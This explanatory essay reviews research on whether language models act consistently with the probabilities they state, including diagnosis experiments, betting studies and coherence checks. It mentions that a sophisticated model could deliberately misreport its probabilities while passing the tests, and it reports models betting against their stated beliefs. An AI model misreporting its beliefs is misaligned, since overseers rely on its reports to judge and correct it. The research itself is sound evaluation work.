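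The test does assume that an action's utility depends only on the outcome, not on other facts of the case. A model that was simply more willing to diagnose older patients, who are ill more often, would fail even if it stated its beliefs sincerely. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because otherwise they could explain any behavior by supposing that the model prefers whatever it does in each case. They count any tendency that helps predict the outcome as part of the model's belief.

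### Whether choices follow the stated probability

A model could pass the sufficiency test by stating random numbers and acting at random, so Yamin and colleagues also test whether its choices move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. For each action a, let d(a) = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much better the action is when the event happens than when it doesn't. The average of d(a), weighted by how often the model takes each action, must never fall as the stated probability rises.

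For example, let d be 1 for diagnosing an illness, 0 for ruling it out and 0.4 for deferring. Suppose that when a model states a probability of 30%, it diagnoses the illness 10% of the time, rules it out 50% of the time and defers 40% of the time. The average of d is then 0.26. If the frequencies at 60% are 50%, 20% and 30%, the average rises to 0.62, as it should. The researchers don't know the real values of d, so they sort the cases into five groups by stated probability and search for any values that make the average rise from each group to the next. Unlike the sufficiency test, this monotonicity test doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

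### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four diagnostic settings. Two settings used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatric expert had built for fever and infant crying. Each setting had 200 cases, with five repetitions, and the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

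A direct statistical test found that actions carried information about the outcome beyond the stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and setting. To measure how much, the researchers trained one program to predict the outcome from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error on new cases.

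| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

By this measure, the improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but on heart disease the stronger models' actions improved the predictions by 10% to 22%. On the monotonicity test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and only Llama on fever clearly failed.

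Some of the extra information may come from noise rather than from anything the model left out. When the researchers repeated the same probability question, the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.10. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning, so two conversations about the same patient can lead to different beliefs.

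Such variation can make a sincere model fail the sufficiency test. Suppose half the patients have a 40% chance of illness and half a 60% chance, and in each conversation the model's belief is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low. Reports of 50% then come equally from both groups. If the model makes its diagnoses in a separate conversation, and diagnoses illness only when its belief reaches 70%, it diagnoses only patients from the 60% group. Among patients for whom it reported 50%, illness is present in 60% of those it diagnoses and 47% of the rest.

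### Telling models about a squared-error score

In a second prompt, Yamin and colleagues told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. For three of the four models, the reports under the two prompts differed by about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt. The typical difference was 0.07 for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 0.09 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.11 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For Llama it was 0.22, more than twice the standard deviation of its repeated answers.

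The lack of a response in three models fits honest, risk-neutral reporting, but it also fits ignoring the stated score, as many models did with stated thresholds. Llama's response is also hard to interpret, because risk aversion would predict a move toward one half and the measure gives only the size of the change, not its direction.

### What passing the tests leaves open

Yamin and colleagues prove that no further test of this kind is possible without assumptions about the utility function. If a model passes both tests and C meets a technical condition, some near-rational decision maker who sincerely held the stated probabilities would have produced exactly the same data. The model itself may not be such a decision maker, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its probabilities.

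A model can also pass the sufficiency test because its actions hardly vary. If it defers on every patient, its action carries no information about any of them. This may explain some of the zeros for diabetes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same four settings, reports that models almost always deferred under some conditions.

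Because both tests leave the utility function open, a model could pass them even if it diagnosed illness less often as its stated probability of illness rose. A decision maker who preferred wrong diagnoses would make the same choices.

### Why uniform shading passes

Risk-averse shading, the distortion that matters most here, also passes both tests. Suppose a model reports as a risk-averse reporter with θ = 2 would under the quadratic score, stating 0.67 whenever it believes 0.8 and 0.33 whenever it believes 0.2. Each report corresponds to exactly one belief, so grouping cases by report gives the same groups as grouping them by belief. If the action carries no extra information once the belief is known, it therefore carries none once the report is known. Shading also keeps the reports in the same order as the beliefs, and with two possible outcomes the monotonicity test uses only that order.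 The same reasoning applies at any positive θ.

The sufficiency test can detect distortions that merge different beliefs. In Offerman and Palley's model of loss aversion, every belief from 0.29 to 0.71 can lead to a report of one half. If an AI model that reports this way treats patients when it believes 0.7 but not when it believes 0.3, it acts differently on patients for whom it reports the same probability. Coarse rounding can also merge different beliefs into one report. With three or more outcomes, the monotonicity test depends on the reported numbers as well as their order, so it could detect some one-to-one distortions too.

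For the same reason, recalibration can't repair a report that fails the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reports by fitting a non-decreasing curve to the observed frequencies. The actions still carried extra information in all 16 combinations, and the estimated amount rose in 15 of them, probably because such a curve has flat stretches that assign the same value to different reports.

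Shading can also distort what researchers infer about a model's preferences. The companion paper treats the stated probabilities as beliefs and estimates the penalties for false positives, false negatives and deferrals that would explain each model's choices. A model that diagnoses illness only when its belief exceeds 0.8 acts as if a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative. If it states 0.67 when its belief is 0.8, the researchers would infer that it treats a false positive as only twice as bad. They checked that random errors in the reports hardly change their estimates, but shading moves all reports toward one half, so it doesn't average out.

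### Comparing bets with stated beliefs

Stating the payoffs allows a stricter test, because each belief then implies a particular choice. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's odds and asked it to bet up to $100 to maximize either a linear or a logarithmic utility function.

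A practice question used a fair coin for which the market gave heads a 25% chance. The best bet on heads is $100 under linear utility and $33 under logarithmic utility. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every version right. On the real questions, however, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its stated belief favored, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side.

Risk aversion can't explain bets on the wrong side. It reduces the stake, but a risk-averse expected utility maximizer never accepts a bet it expects to lose money on. Treating the market's odds as evidence wouldn't explain these bets either. The models saw those odds only after stating their beliefs and may have updated on them, but moving partway toward the market would shrink the best bet without reversing it. The models mostly chose the same side under both utility functions, so their bets weren't random, but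 they seem to have followed something other than the stated probability. Better calibration hardly predicted more consistent behavior across the study's experiments, which also tested when models looked up an answer and when they gave in to a user's challenge.

These models are now old, but small recent ones have similar problems. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to 12 billion parameters on decisions with stated costs, some worded as bets. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. With reasoning, the rate fell to 5–8% for three of the models.

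Introducing payoffs also changed the models' stated probabilities, by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise when they answered without reasoning. Training the models to keep their original beliefs and choose the best action reduced this shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. The training also reduced the contradictions, though less reliably for kinds of payoff it didn't include. The study counts a decision as wrong if it doesn't minimize expected loss, so some of the errors could be risk aversion. If the loss is 10 for acting wrongly and 1 for wrongly holding back, a risk-neutral model acts when its belief exceeds 0.91, while a risk-averse model with θ = 0.1 acts only above 0.94.

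Models follow their stated beliefs more closely when those beliefs are in their context. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents in a simulated market acted on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors do, and attributes this to the forecast appearing in the text just before the trade. In the companion paper on medical decisions, the share of GPT-5's high-reasoning decisions that fitted a single set of costs rose from 75% to 100% when the prompt included the model's own stated probability. This agreement may show only that the model uses a number in its context, and it does not make the number accurate. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models stated a confidence and then decided whether to give their answer to a user. Their confidence tracked this decision more closely than it tracked correctness.

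*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measures how useful a model's stated confidence would be to users, without testing whether the model would act on it. It averages a user's payoff over all confidence thresholds, much as Wu, Liu and colleagues did to derive the RLCR reward.

### Detecting a shift in the whole scale

Smolin and Wilder's comparison of different wordings could reveal some of the shading that the utility-free tests miss. They estimated the stated probability at which each model switched between actions, using instructions that gave either a probability threshold, the penalties for errors or the terms of a bet. The strongest model switched close to the instructed thresholds under all three wordings.

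If a model shaded its reports but acted on its real beliefs, its switching points would move toward one half under every wording. With θ = 2, a model told to act above 20% would switch at a stated 33%. Risk aversion about payoffs would shift the switching points for bets but not those for plain thresholds. A model that misapplied the instructions could produce either pattern.

Comparing a model's reports with one another can also expose shading, without requiring choices or outcomes. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all, and coherent probabilities never allow one. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the question could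 increase tenfold.

Shading creates such opportunities even when the model's beliefs are coherent. Suppose a model believes that three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur, are equally likely, and a researcher asks about each one separately. With θ = 2 under the quadratic score, it reports about 0.41 each time. If it would trade at those prices, a trader could sell it one ticket on each outcome, with each ticket paying $1 if its outcome occurs. The trader would collect about $1.24 and pay out $1. A risk-neutral model that believed each outcome had a probability of 0.41 would offer the trader the same profit.
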